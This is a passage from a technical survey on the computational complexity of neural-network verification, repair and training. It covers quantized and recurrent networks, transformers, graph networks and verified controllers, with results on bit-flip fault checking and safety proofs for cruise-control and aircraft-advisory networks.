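Training reuses weights heavily, because the same weights have to fit every data point. The question is whether some choice of weights keeps the total error on a given data set at or below a target. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow proved in 2021 that this problem is ∃ℝ-complete for networks with one hidden layer of identity nodes. But their proof uses specially designed connections, and a fully connected network could fit their data trivially.

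*Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃R-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2023) removed this weakness by proving the same result for fully connected networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLUs and two outputs, even when the target error is zero and the data contain only 13 different labels. With one output, the problem is in NP. The paper also showed that some data sets of whole numbers can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights.

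These results describe the worst-case difficulty of finding the best possible weights. If there are more hidden nodes than data points and no two points contradict each other, an exact fit always exists. Gradient descent trains networks with millions of nodes, but in general it isn't guaranteed to reach the best weights. Bertschinger and colleagues suspect that approximate training might be in NP, because rounded weights may be good enough, but they know of no proof.

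### Repair

A repair should fix the violation while changing as little as possible, so that earlier evidence about the network still applies. Wurm asks whether

*there exist new weights w, at most k of them different from the old ones, such that for all x in A, N_w(x) is in B.*

The problem then has two quantifier blocks. If the new weights come from a finite grid, it is in Σ₂ᴾ, for the same reason as robust training at fixed precision. If they can be any real numbers within given limits, Wurm places the problem in ∃∀ℝ, one level above ∃ℝ.

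Wurm conjectures that both versions are complete for their classes. A short reduction from trigger detection proves this for the grid version. The reduction replaces each patch value with a weight of 0 or 1 on an edge from an input fixed at 1. Weights that satisfy the constraint for all the other inputs then correspond exactly to a trigger.

The continuous version is at least ∃ℝ-hard. Wurm's hard instances for weight faults have only one allowed input, so relabelling "unsafe" as "acceptable" turns finding a fault into finding a repair. It is less clear whether the problem is complete for ∃∀ℝ. Once the weights are chosen, only an ordinary safety query remains, so the complexity may be lower.

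The choice between a grid and a continuum also affects whether a repair still works once the weights are stored. Suppose the network that returns the larger of two inputs must stay at or below 1.5, and engineers may change only the output weight on the second ReLU. Lowering it from 1 to 0.75 works, because the output at x₂ = 2 is then 1.5. If the hardware keeps one decimal place, 0.75 may round to 0.8, which raises the output to 1.6. A search over the permitted values would have chosen 0.7. Wurm points out that existing repair tools search continuously and then round, so they solve a different problem from finding a repair among the values the hardware can store.

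### What certified methods can prove

Bit flips are easier to encode than continuous errors, because a stored weight can only take finitely many new values. Zhang and colleagues' tool, BFAVerifier, gives each possible value a binary variable and requires exactly one of these variables to be 1. The weight is then a choice among constants, and a mixed-integer solver can handle the query. Deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete and proving that there is none is co-NP-complete, although Zhang and colleagues describe the second problem as NP-complete.

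BFAVerifier first replaces each weight in turn with an interval that covers all its possible values, and propagates bounds through the network. It sends only the weights that this step can't clear to the mixed-integer solver, because solving one large program for all the weights would be slow. For 8-bit networks, the bounding step took about 15 GPU-hours in total, compared with 488 for checking every flipped value separately.

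| Networks | Queries | Proved safe | Attack found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifiers, 8-bit, one flipped bit, fixed images | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| Retrained 8-bit ACAS Xu networks, up to 1, 2 or 4 flipped bits | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |

In both rows of the table, the attacker could change any one weight or bias, and each query had a one-hour limit. Across all its settings, the tool decided all 2,160 queries about the small digit classifiers.

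The ACAS Xu networks had all satisfied the constraints before the attack, so corrupting one parameter was enough to break the constraint in at least 133 of the 165 cases. But for each constraint, the bounding step ruled out at least 98 percent of the parameters as vulnerable, on average. Every vulnerable parameter is among the remaining ones, so engineers could protect just the remaining ones, for example with error-correcting memory.

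Continuous errors in whole layers require other methods. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) bounded how much weight changes of a given size can reduce the gap between two classes' scores. *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) obtained tighter guarantees by tracking the set of values that each layer can produce. If the image is fixed and only one layer's weights vary, that layer's output is linear in the errors, so the method describes its set of values exactly. The method can overestimate the set after later ReLUs, so it is sound but incomplete.

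Zubair and colleagues used ModelStar to test a digit classifier with five hidden layers on 200 images. When all 802,816 weights in the first layer could vary by up to 0.03 percent of the layer's weight range, ModelStar proved that 189 images kept their correct label. A 2020 method by Weng and colleagues proved this for 52. If two layers vary, errors in one multiply errors in the other, and ModelStar replaces the products with looser linear bounds. It still verified all 200 images at some tolerances where the older method verified none. Since this network is fully connected and its errors are independent, the inequalities for weights read once would describe it exactly, but they would produce a large mixed-integer program.

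On a convolutional network, ModelStar verified all 20 test images with weight errors of up to 0.5 percent in the first convolutional layer, but only up to about 0.03 percent in the fifth. Part of the drop occurs because ModelStar saves memory in the later layers by merging many weight errors into one error per node.

These tolerances are small compared with the rounding errors on many devices. VeriVITAL's *Weight Perturbation (ModelStar)*, a tutorial for the method, relates them to the number of bits per weight. Rounding to 8 bits can change a weight by about 0.2 percent of the range, so a guarantee at 0.03 percent would cover rounding to 11 bits but not to 8 bits.

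## How do activation functions and number formats change the complexity?

Unknown weights make verification harder because they multiply other unknowns. Some activation functions also multiply unknowns, even when every weight is fixed. Number formats matter too, because most of the results so far assume exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds values to a limited number of bits.

### Beyond piecewise linear activations

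A violation query combines linear conditions with one condition y = f(z) for each node, where f is the activation function. Wurm (2023), in *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks*, classified activation functions by how hard it is to solve such combinations:

| Activation function | Complexity of the violation query |
|---|---|
| Identity | In P |
| Piecewise linear but not linear, such as ReLU or a step function | NP-complete |
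| Polynomial of degree 2 or more, such as z² | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Exponential and various S-shaped functions | ∃ℝ-hard |

Queries for piecewise linear activation functions with rational coefficients are in NP for the same reason as with ReLUs. Wurm also proved that the query is NP-hard for every non-linear activation function that is continuous on some interval, so replacing ReLU with a smooth function doesn't make the worst case easy.

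Polynomial activations make verification harder because, as before, squares can express products. Higher powers can express squares. For example, (z + 1)³ − z³ = 3z² + 3z + 1, so two cubic nodes can replace a square node.

The exponential function turns products into sums. The ∃ℝ-complete problem behind the results on weight faults has constraints of the form a + b = c and a · b = 1. To encode it, each unknown gets its own input s and an exponential node that outputs a = e^s. The constraint a · b = 1 then becomes the condition that two inputs add up to zero, and a + b = c is a linear condition on the outputs. In the earlier example, b + b = a and a · b = 1 become e^s = 2e^t and s + t = 0 for two inputs s and t. The only solution is s = (ln 2)/2, about 0.347, and t = −s.

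### Tarski's exponential function problem

Algorithms exist for every problem in ∃ℝ, though they may be slow. But for networks with sigmoid nodes, which compute σ(z) = e^z/(e^z + 1), nobody knows whether an algorithm can answer every violation query.

The question is related to one Tarski raised in the 1950s, which is whether an algorithm can still decide every sentence about the real numbers if sentences may use the exponential function as well as addition and multiplication. Bollig's notes from April 2026 list the problem as open. In the 1990s, Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

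Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that the two questions are equivalent for networks with four activation functions: ReLU, sigmoid, tanh (a sigmoid rescaled to run from −1 to 1) and NLReLU, which computes ln(ReLU(z) + 1).

One direction follows by translating violation queries directly into instances of Tarski's problem. The condition y = σ(x) becomes (e^x + 1) · y = e^x, and similar equations describe tanh and NLReLU. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would therefore answer every violation query.

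The other direction has to build multiplication and the exponential function out of activation functions and linear conditions:

- **Inverses.** "There exists a with σ(a) = x" makes a equal to σ⁻¹(x), which is ln x − ln(1 − x) for x between 0 and 1. In the same way, tanh⁻¹(x) is half of ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x).
- **Logarithm.** For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) = ln x. For x between 0 and 1, the unwanted terms cancel in σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x. At x = 1/2 this gives 0 − 1.099 + 0.405 = −0.693, the logarithm of 1/2.
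- **Exponential.** y = e^x means that x = ln y.
- **Product.** For positive numbers, c = a · b means that ln c = ln a + ln b. Separate cases handle zero and negative numbers.

The equivalence relates violation queries, which have a single "there exists" block, to Tarski's problem, which allows any nesting of quantifiers. Every sentence with exponentials is equivalent to one with a single "there exists" block, but Isac and colleagues know of no general method for finding it. They therefore replace e^x with e^(1/(1 + x²)). Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that such a method exists for it, and that deciding sentences with this function would settle Tarski's problem. Bollig proves a version of the equivalence in which queries about networks may also nest quantifiers, so the translation can keep each quantifier and doesn't need to replace e^x.

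NLReLU is rare in practice, and Isac and colleagues left removing it as future work. In fact, the sigmoid alone is enough. Let b be the number with σ(b) = 2/3, so that e^b = 2. If σ(a) = p, then

*σ(a + b) = 2p/(1 + p) = 2 − 2/(1 + p).*

A query can therefore express the reciprocal of any number between 1 and 2. Scaling by constants extends this to any bounded range of positive numbers, and reciprocals give squares and products, as in the proof about weight faults. Numbers can be multiplied this way only if they are bounded, but every real number is a ratio of two bounded ones. Macintyre and Wilkie's function uses e^s only for s between 0 and 1, where e^s equals σ(s)/(1 − σ(s)), so an algorithm for all sigmoid networks would settle Tarski's problem too.

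*Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) reports a similar result for training. An algorithm for training sigmoid networks exists exactly when there is one for deciding formulas of real arithmetic with exponentiation that have a single block of "there exists" quantifiers.

Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that an algorithm can verify sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. The inputs in such a network appear only inside exponentials, so a substitution can turn the query into one about polynomials. For instance, with u = e^(x₁) and v = e^(x₂), the term e^(2x₁ − 3x₂) becomes u²/v³. The substitution fails if a value appears both inside and outside an exponential, as happens in a second layer or when a constraint compares inputs with outputs.

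### Exact ties and approximate answers

The difficulty arises when the network's maximum output exactly equals the limit set by the constraint. Suppose a network computes σ(x) + σ(−x), which equals 1 for every x, and the constraint requires the output to be at most 1. A solver can split the inputs into ever smaller intervals and bound the output on each, but the bounds will usually stay slightly above 1. If the limit is 1.001, the same method soon proves the constraint, and if it is 0.999, any input is a counterexample. On a bounded set of inputs, the method finishes unless the maximum equals the limit exactly. Algebra proves the constraint in this example, but nobody has a method that settles every case of exact equality.

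Ties between scores can even prevent a solver from checking a single input. Wurm pointed out in 2024 that it may be impossible to tell which of two scores is larger, because scores can be irrational. Computing more digits eventually distinguishes two different scores but never shows that two scores are equal.

Allowing a small error removes this obstacle. Suppose the solver must answer "yes" if the output reaches 0 somewhere and "no" if it stays below −ε everywhere, and may give either answer in between. Isac and colleagues credit earlier work with showing that the approximate problem is NP-complete for Lipschitz-continuous activations, which include ReLU and the sigmoid. Such functions never stretch a distance by more than a fixed factor. (Isac and colleagues define the approximate question as whether the output reaches −ε. That is another exact question, since adding ε to the output's bias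 turns it into the original one, so the freedom to give either answer is essential.)

The approximate problem is in NP because a rounded input is a good enough witness. For example, if each layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 100, six layers stretch them by at most 10¹². Rounding the inputs to 16 decimal places then changes the output by at most 0.00005. The number of digits needed grows only in proportion to the network's depth.

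Isac and colleagues also show how to reduce a constraint with many linear conditions to a test of whether one output is at least 0. Two values y₁ and y₂ are both at least 0 exactly when

*−ReLU(−y₁) − ReLU(−y₂) ≥ 0.*

For a strict condition such as y < 0, the network receives an extra input ε, where 0 < ε ≤ 1, and tests whether −y − ε ≥ 0. The published construction builds "or" from "and" and "not", which can give wrong answers. For example, with y = −0.1 and ε = 1, it accepts "y ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0" even though y is negative. Applying "not" only to individual conditions and computing "or" as a maximum fixes this.

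### Finite precision and PSPACE

A fixed number format also removes the problem with ties. If each input has 8 bits, a counterexample is short, and one can check it by running the network with the deployed version's rounding. The violation query is therefore in NP for any activation function whose rounded value is quick to compute.

This seems to conflict with a well-known theorem by Henzinger and colleagues that verifying quantized networks against bit-vector constraints is PSPACE-hard. Their proof starts from formulas over true/false variables with any number of alternating quantifiers. It stores a variable's values for all possible cases in the bits of one very long number.

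In the sentence "for all u there exists v such that u and v differ", u has two possible values, so the numbers need two bits, one for each value of u. The network outputs the constant 01 for u, and the solver chooses the bits for v. The sentence is true because the solver can choose 10, which differs from 01 in both places. In "there exists v such that for all u, u and v differ", v must not depend on u, so the network copies the first bit of v into both places. This sentence is false because v can then only be 00 or 11, and neither differs from 01 in both places.

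With k "for all" variables, each number needs 2ᵏ bits. For k = 100, that is more than 10³⁰ bits, yet the query can specify this width in 101 binary digits. The query still has only one "there exists" block, but the witness for that block can be exponentially long.

Henzinger and colleagues took the theorem as evidence that quantized networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones, and that this difficulty partly explains why tools for quantized networks lag behind. They noted that their constraint language can express more than the linear conditions most users need.

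Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, consider the theorem widely misunderstood. They classify the problem by the constraint language and by how the query specifies the number format:

| Network and number format | Linear constraints | Bit-vector constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational arithmetic | NP-complete | not considered |
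| Weights already stored in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational weights, separate fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, separate floating-point format, constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, separate floating-point format, any exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

NEXPTIME contains the problems whose yes-answers have exponentially long proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. In the last three rows, the query gives the bit-width in binary, so the width can be exponential in the length of the query. If the weights are already in the format, the network's file must contain numbers of that width, so a counterexample is not exponentially longer than the file.

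Alsmann and colleagues say the richer constraint language raises the complexity to PSPACE. Their table shows that this language isn't enough by itself, because verification with bit-vector constraints remains NP-complete when the weights are already quantized. The complexity rises to PSPACE only when the constraints can refer to individual bits and the bit width is given separately in binary.

So neither the theorem nor the jump in complexity explains why a 6-bit or 8-bit network is slow to verify. Henzinger and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the encoding matters a lot. On a 6-bit digit classifier, the better of two existing setups solved 115 of 391 robustness queries, while their improved encoding solved 318.

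Quantization doesn't make the worst case easier either. The network that encodes a 3-SAT formula needs only the constants 0, 1/2 and 1, and its sums are no larger than the number of clauses, so even a low-precision format can represent it exactly.

### Reading numbers one bit at a time

Henzinger and colleagues' networks shift numbers by exponentially many places at once. The rational weights in Alsmann and colleagues' table can't do this directly, because a weight of 2 to the power −2ᵏ has exponentially many digits. But shifting by one place is enough for PSPACE-hardness.

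Suppose a computer has s bits of memory and runs for at most 2ˢ steps. Let the network have s inputs, each storing the history of one memory bit, with one binary digit per step. Halving an input and rounding down moves each step's digit into the place of the step before it. A bit-vector constraint can then compare every step with the next at once and check that the computer followed its program.

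The proof of the upper bound also treats each binary place as a step. Alsmann and colleagues build a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads symbols one at a time. It reads the network's inputs and outputs together, starting with the lowest bit, and checks the arithmetic as one would on paper. To check that y = 3x, for example, it multiplies each bit of x by 3, adds the carry, compares the last bit of the result with the corresponding bit of y, and carries the rest. The carry never exceeds 2, however long the numbers are.

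For a whole network, the automaton works as follows:

1. It guesses the activation pattern and how each weighted sum will round.
2. At each place, it updates one carry per sum and a counter for its position.
3. At the end, it checks that the signs of the sums match the activation pattern and that the rounding guesses were right.

A second automaton reads the same bits and checks the bit-vector constraint. For each equation in the constraint, it only has to store whether the two sides have matched so far.

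The combined automaton can have exponentially many states, but describing any one of them takes only polynomial space. A violation exists exactly when some sequence of bits leads to an accepting state. An algorithm can search for this sequence by guessing one bit at a time and storing only the current state. Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that such guessing can be eliminated while still using only polynomial space, so the problem is in PSPACE.

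This method is hard to apply to floating-point numbers, which consist of a string of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. Adding 1.101 × 2⁹ and 1.011 × 2² requires first shifting the second number by seven places. An automaton that reads both numbers from their lowest digits therefore has to remember seven digits until they line up. If the exponents can be far apart and the numbers are exponentially long, it may have to remember exponentially many digits.

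If the exponent width is constant, the largest relevant shift is constant too, so the automaton can store the digits it needs. Alsmann and colleagues consider this realistic because hardware formats often share an exponent width and differ in precision. For example, the common formats bf16 and fp32 both have 8-bit exponents. For arbitrary exponent widths, their best method is to guess an exponentially long input and run the network on it, which gives the NEXPTIME bound. They leave open whether a better method exists or whether the problem is NEXPTIME-complete.

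The proofs of the upper bounds for exponentially wide formats also have a gap when weights such as 1/3 have infinite binary expansions. Each digit of a product then depends on many earlier digits of both factors, and the automaton's carries can't hold them all. The proof for linear constraints assumes that quantizing the weights takes polynomial time, but writing out 1/3 to 2ᵏ places takes exponential time. It also relies on linear programs having short solutions, but such a solution may be 1/3, which no finite binary format represents exactly. These problems don't affect 8-bit or 32-bit networks, because their counterexamples are short.

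Graph neural networks, which update the value at each node of a graph using its neighbours' values, can still be hard to verify when each number has few bits, because the counterexample may be a large graph. Verification is PSPACE-complete for networks that use a fixed-width format throughout (*Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, 2025). For networks that also have a readout, which combines the values from the whole graph, *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) gives an upper bound of NEXPTIME or its complement, depending on the question. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can verify certain graph networks, so limited precision may make verification possible for some models.

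## What happens when the model has memory, attention or a feedback loop?

Graph networks are one of several kinds of model whose input has no fixed size. A text can have any number of words, and a controller can run for any number of steps. The violation query then becomes

*there exist a length n and inputs x₁, …, xₙ for which the model violates the constraint.*

For one fixed n, this is an ordinary query. A solver can connect n copies of the network and search for all n inputs in a single block, much as it uses two copies to check fairness. But "there exists n" doesn't fit into such a formula, because n determines how many variables the formula has. A solver can try n = 1, then n = 2, and so on. This search eventually finds a violation if one exists, but otherwise it never ends, and proving safety requires some other argument that covers all the longer inputs. For some models, no general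 method can find such arguments, and the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and computes each new hidden state from the old one and the next symbol. Bollig proves that for recurrent networks with ReLU nodes, it is undecidable whether some sequence makes the output reach a given threshold.

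The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle known to be undecidable. There are several kinds of tile, each with one string of 0s and 1s on top and another on the bottom. The question is whether one can lay tiles in a row, using each kind as often as needed, so that the top and the bottom spell the same string. For example, if tile a has 1 on top and 11 on the bottom, and tile b has 110 on top and 10 on the bottom, then the row ab spells 1110 on both the top and the bottom.

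A machine can store each string as a single number p that starts at 0. Reading a 1 changes p to p/2 + 1/2, and reading a 0 changes it to p/2. This puts the new digit directly after the binary point. After tile a, the top and bottom numbers are 1/2 and 3/4. After ab, both are 7/16, or 0.0111 in binary. If every string on the tiles starts with 1, different strings give different numbers. Replacing each 0 with 10 and each 1 with 11 turns any puzzle into one of this kind.

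Let p be the number for the top and q the number for the bottom, and let r = (1 + p − q)/2. The product r(1 − r) is 1/4 if p = q and smaller otherwise. So the puzzle has a solution exactly when some sequence of tiles makes this product 1/4.

Bollig computes the product with a probabilistic automaton, a machine that moves at random between finitely many states. The stored numbers are the probabilities of being in particular states, and each symbol updates them by a linear rule. Products can also be updated linearly. For example, when p becomes p/2 + 1/2, p² becomes p²/4 + p/2 + 1/4, which is linear in p² and p.

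The recurrent network then simulates the automaton, with the probabilities as its hidden state. Each symbol needs its own update rule, but the network has only one set of weights. It therefore keeps a separate copy of every state for each symbol. The copy for symbol a computes

*ReLU(s + xₐ − 1),*

where s is the new probability under the rule for a, and xₐ is 1 if the current symbol is a and 0 otherwise. Since s is never more than 1, the node returns s for the right symbol and 0 for any other.

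In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that recurrent networks can simulate every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Many questions about these networks are therefore undecidable, because no algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will ever stop.

All these constructions store unlimited information in the digits of a number. If the hidden nodes can only output 0 or 1, the question becomes decidable. A network with n hidden nodes then has at most 2ⁿ hidden states, so a longer sequence must visit some state twice, and one can cut out the part between the two visits. The same argument applies to any number format with a fixed number of bits. As with quantized networks and bit-vector constraints, guessing the sequence one symbol at a time puts the problem in PSPACE. This helps little in practice, since 100 nodes with 8 bits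 each have 2⁸⁰⁰ possible states.

### One small network applied repeatedly

The narrow networks of Bournez and colleagues, with at most four nodes per layer, needed more layers for every step of the computer they simulated. Running one such network repeatedly on its own output avoids the extra layers. For every Turing machine, there is a single network that takes four numbers between 0 and 1, returns four numbers, and simulates the machine in this way with no further input. The network's depth depends on the machine but not on how long the machine runs. A universal machine can run any program stored in its memory, so the one fixed network that simulates it can also run every program.

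The violation query asks whether some starting point in a given box ever reaches a target box. Its complexity depends on the limit on the number of steps:

| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
| n, written in unary (as n marks) | NP-complete |
| n, written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

A limit of one million steps takes a million marks to write in unary but only 20 digits in binary. If the limit n is in unary, running the network for n steps takes time polynomial in the length of the query, so a starting point that leads to a violation is a short proof of it. If n is in binary, the run can be exponentially long, and exponentially many digits of the starting point can affect it. Unary usually reflects a solver's work more fairly, since a solver that makes one copy of the network per step has to write out every copy.

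Without a limit, the problem is undecidable even if the box contains a single starting point. The solver then has only one input to check, and the question is whether a program ever stops.

Allowing a small error doesn't help here, although it made verification of sigmoid networks easier. The leading digits of one of the four numbers record what the simulated machine is doing, so the outputs can differ clearly depending on whether the machine has stopped. Bournez and colleagues prove that, without a step limit, approximating the lowest output to within any fixed error below 1/4 is undecidable.

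The simulation has to be exact, because the network multiplies a stored number by 4 whenever the machine moves along its memory. After k moves, an error of ε grows to 4ᵏε. Bournez and colleagues therefore expect verification to be easier for networks that never increase the distance between two points, but they haven't proved it. Rounding also breaks the construction, because with 32-bit numbers the four values have only 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, and the network must eventually repeat an earlier one.

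### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process a text all at once as a list of tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, an *attention head* gives every position a score for every other position, turns the scores into weights, and computes a weighted average of the values at those positions. The usual weighting function is softmax, which makes the weights proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Theorists often use hardmax instead, which divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score.

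An attention score is a product of two vectors that both depend on the input. If the inputs are real numbers, such as pixel values, the violation query therefore needs multiplication as well as addition over the reals, and softmax adds exponentials. Text avoids the need to reason about these operations symbolically, because each token comes from a finite vocabulary and one can guess the tokens and run the model. The difficulty of verification then depends on how long the text can be.

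Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied encoders, transformers that read a text and return a verdict such as "spam". They asked how hard it is to decide whether any text leads to a given verdict:

| Arithmetic | Length of the text | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Any | Undecidable |
| Number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length | Any | Undecidable |
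| Exact | At most n, in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Exact | At most n, in unary | NP-complete |
| Fixed number of bits, periodic position signal | Any | In NEXPTIME |
| Fixed number of bits, any position signal | Any | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

The position signal is a list of numbers added to each token's values to mark its place in the text.

The proof of undecidability uses another tile puzzle. Each token is a tile, and the text lists the rows of a triangle, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. Rules determine which tiles may be adjacent, within a row and between rows. It is undecidable whether such a triangle exists with a given first and last tile, because each row can record the contents of a computer's memory at one step. An encoder can check the rules with attention. A tile at position k has its right-hand neighbour at position k + 1, and if its row contains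 m tiles, the matching tile in the next row is at position k + m. These checks only require arithmetic on positions, and about log n bits are enough to number n positions, so the second row of the table is no easier than the first.

An encoder with a fixed number of bits can't distinguish every position in a long enough text. Suppose the position signal repeats every p tokens. Two copies of the same token at the same point in the period then have identical values in every layer, since attention gives both the same averages. The rest of the text affects them only through a limited number of rounded sums. If a text is long enough, these running sums must take the same values at two places a multiple of p apart, and cutting out the text between them doesn't change the verdict. The shortest text with a given verdict is therefore at most exponentially long. For arbitrary position signals, which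 can take exponentially long to start repeating, Sälzer and colleagues prove that the problem is decidable and NEXPTIME-hard, but not that it is in NEXPTIME.

Their undecidability proof requires hardmax, and they left the softmax case open. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) cites a 2026 proof that verification is undecidable for both hardmax and softmax when precision is finite but unlimited. It also considers transformers whose attention heads each attend to exactly one position. Deciding whether two of these transformers give the same verdict on every text is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, and it contains NEXPTIME.

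### Checking a language model over all prompts

Suppose a developer wants to prove that no prompt of up to n tokens makes a language model write something that a given filter program rejects. The model runs in a loop, writing one token at a time and adding each one to its input. If the reply is limited to m tokens and the model always picks the most likely next token, a violating prompt is a short proof that the constraint fails, which anyone can check by running the model and the filter. The violation query is therefore in NP, as it is for an ordinary ReLU network, provided n and m are written in unary.

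*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves by a reduction from 3-SAT that deciding whether a transformer has a prompt that makes it behave as required on a given dataset is NP-complete, and therefore hard in the worst case. Trying every prompt is infeasible because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. A proof for prompts of up to 100 tokens also may not hold for longer ones.

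Most chatbots choose tokens at random, so almost any reply has some tiny probability, and a model would nearly always violate a constraint that bans every possible bad reply. A more useful constraint limits the total probability of a bad reply. With this constraint, running the model once is no longer enough to check a prompt, because one has to add up the probabilities of a huge number of replies.

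Verification stays decidable in principle for a model with a fixed number format and a fixed context window (the largest number of tokens it can read at once), because the window can hold only a finite, though extremely large, number of different inputs. This argument no longer applies if the model can also write to external files of unlimited size and read them back.

A sound but incomplete verifier can still prove particular constraints on particular transformers. Sälzer and colleagues note that all the transformer verification methods they knew of were incomplete, so the theorems do not directly apply to those methods.

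### Graph networks

For graph networks, the size of the graph corresponds to the length of the text. A typical constraint requires the network to classify as essential every power plant that serves more than a thousand users, whatever the rest of the grid looks like.

The earlier PSPACE-completeness result for fixed-width formats covers networks without a global readout. After L layers, a node's value depends only on nodes at most L steps away, so a solver can explore those nodes one branch at a time and reuse its memory. A readout makes every node depend on the whole graph. The 2026 paper *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* proves that finding a violation is then NEXPTIME-complete, so the earlier upper bound can't be improved.

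The hardness proof describes a grid of 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ nodes in a short formula and uses the readout to count nodes, which ensures that the graph has no extra nodes that the rules don't cover. Filling this grid with matching tiles encodes an exponentially long computation. NEXPTIME is known to be larger than NP, so the problem is not in NP, whether or not P = NP.

The proof of the upper bound sorts nodes into types by the values they take during the computation. There are at most exponentially many types, and only the number of nodes of each type and the types of their neighbours matter. The proof assumes that adding c copies of k gives the same result as multiplying k by c. This holds for some fixed-point formats but not for floating-point numbers, where rounding may make the two results differ.

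The violation query becomes NP-complete if the graph has at most n nodes, with n written in unary. A prototype that translated the network into C code for a model checker still became much slower when the graph grew from one node to two.

### Controllers in a physical loop

A controller's decisions change the physical system, which determines the controller's next inputs. The strong-right constraint for ACAS Xu covers a single decision. A proof that two aircraft never collide has to cover every sequence of decisions and the aircraft's motion between decisions.

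The most direct approach is to unroll the loop for a limited time. A tool computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one decision, then uses this set as the starting point for the next one. The sets usually also include states the system can't reach, and this excess builds up at each step, so the guarantees tend to cover only seconds, whereas a cruise control has to be safe on a journey of any length.

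Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid the unrolling with a method called VerSAILLE. It has three steps:

1. Write down a *control envelope*, the set of actions that a controller may take in each state.
2. Prove that the system stays safe forever if every action comes from the envelope. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with physical processes. It also provides an *invariant*, a set of safe states that contains every starting state and that no allowed action can leave.
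3. Ask a network verifier whether there exists a state in the invariant for which the network chooses an action outside the envelope.

If the answer is no, the first action keeps the system inside the invariant, so the second action does too, and so on without end. The query in step 3 involves one copy of the network and one decision, yet it proves safety for unlimited time. This doesn't contradict the undecidability results, because someone has to supply the invariant, and no algorithm can find one for every safe system. (An automatic search for it would also add a quantifier block: "there exists an invariant such that for all states …".)

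In the cruise-control example, one car follows another that drives at a constant speed. The maximum braking is 100 in the model's units, so a follower closing in at speed v needs a gap of v²/200 to stop closing in. The invariant contains the states where the gap is positive and at least this large. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows other accelerations only if the follower will still have enough room to brake at the next decision, up to 0.1 seconds later.

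The term v²/200 is not linear, so ordinary verifiers for ReLU networks can't handle the condition. Teuber and colleagues built a second method, Mosaic, which replaces curved boundaries with straight ones that enclose them and passes the resulting linear queries to an existing verifier. The verifier returns each violation with a region of inputs on which the network is linear. Another solver then checks the original curved condition on that region, where the only unknowns are the few physical inputs. The combination is sound and complete for piecewise linear networks.

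| System | ReLU nodes | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 256 | Unsafe for about 3% of inputs | 1.5–5 minutes |
| Cruise control, retrained | 256 | Safe except at very small gaps | 1–5 minutes |
| Aircraft, 2 of 8 previous advisories | 270 | Safe | 17–21 minutes |
| Aircraft, the other 6 | 270 | Unsafe | 3.7–5.5 hours |

An action outside the envelope doesn't always lead to a crash, because an envelope may forbid some safe actions. But the first cruise-control network did cause crashes, including one after a wrong decision at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25. That crash was avoidable, because the car needed a gap of only 3.1 to stop. Teuber and colleagues then retrained the network in two rounds, starting some of the practice runs from the violations they had found. The remaining violations all had gaps below 0.08, which a backup emergency brake could handle.

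The aircraft networks give vertical advisories, unlike the ACAS Xu networks discussed earlier. Their proofs cover only intruders in level flight and leave out "clear of conflict" advisories. The two safe cases were when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", and even these had violations when the intruder was climbing or descending. In one of the unsafe cases, the network issued an advisory to climb and then one to descend, which led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

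Another network steered an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It flew the airship for 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash, but verification, which took 4.1 hours, found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The dangerous sequences of gusts had not occurred in testing because the simulation's random wind was very unlikely to produce them.

Teuber and colleagues also ran four unrolling tools on the cruise-control problem, using 0.009 percent of the states that their own method, VerSAILLE, covered. One tool took 711 seconds to prove the system safe for 0.1 seconds, and the other three proved nothing. The choice of problem favours VerSAILLE, because cruise control has a simple, known invariant. VerSAILLE can't be used on a system without one, but unrolling can still give a guarantee for a limited time.

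## How far do solvers get in practice?

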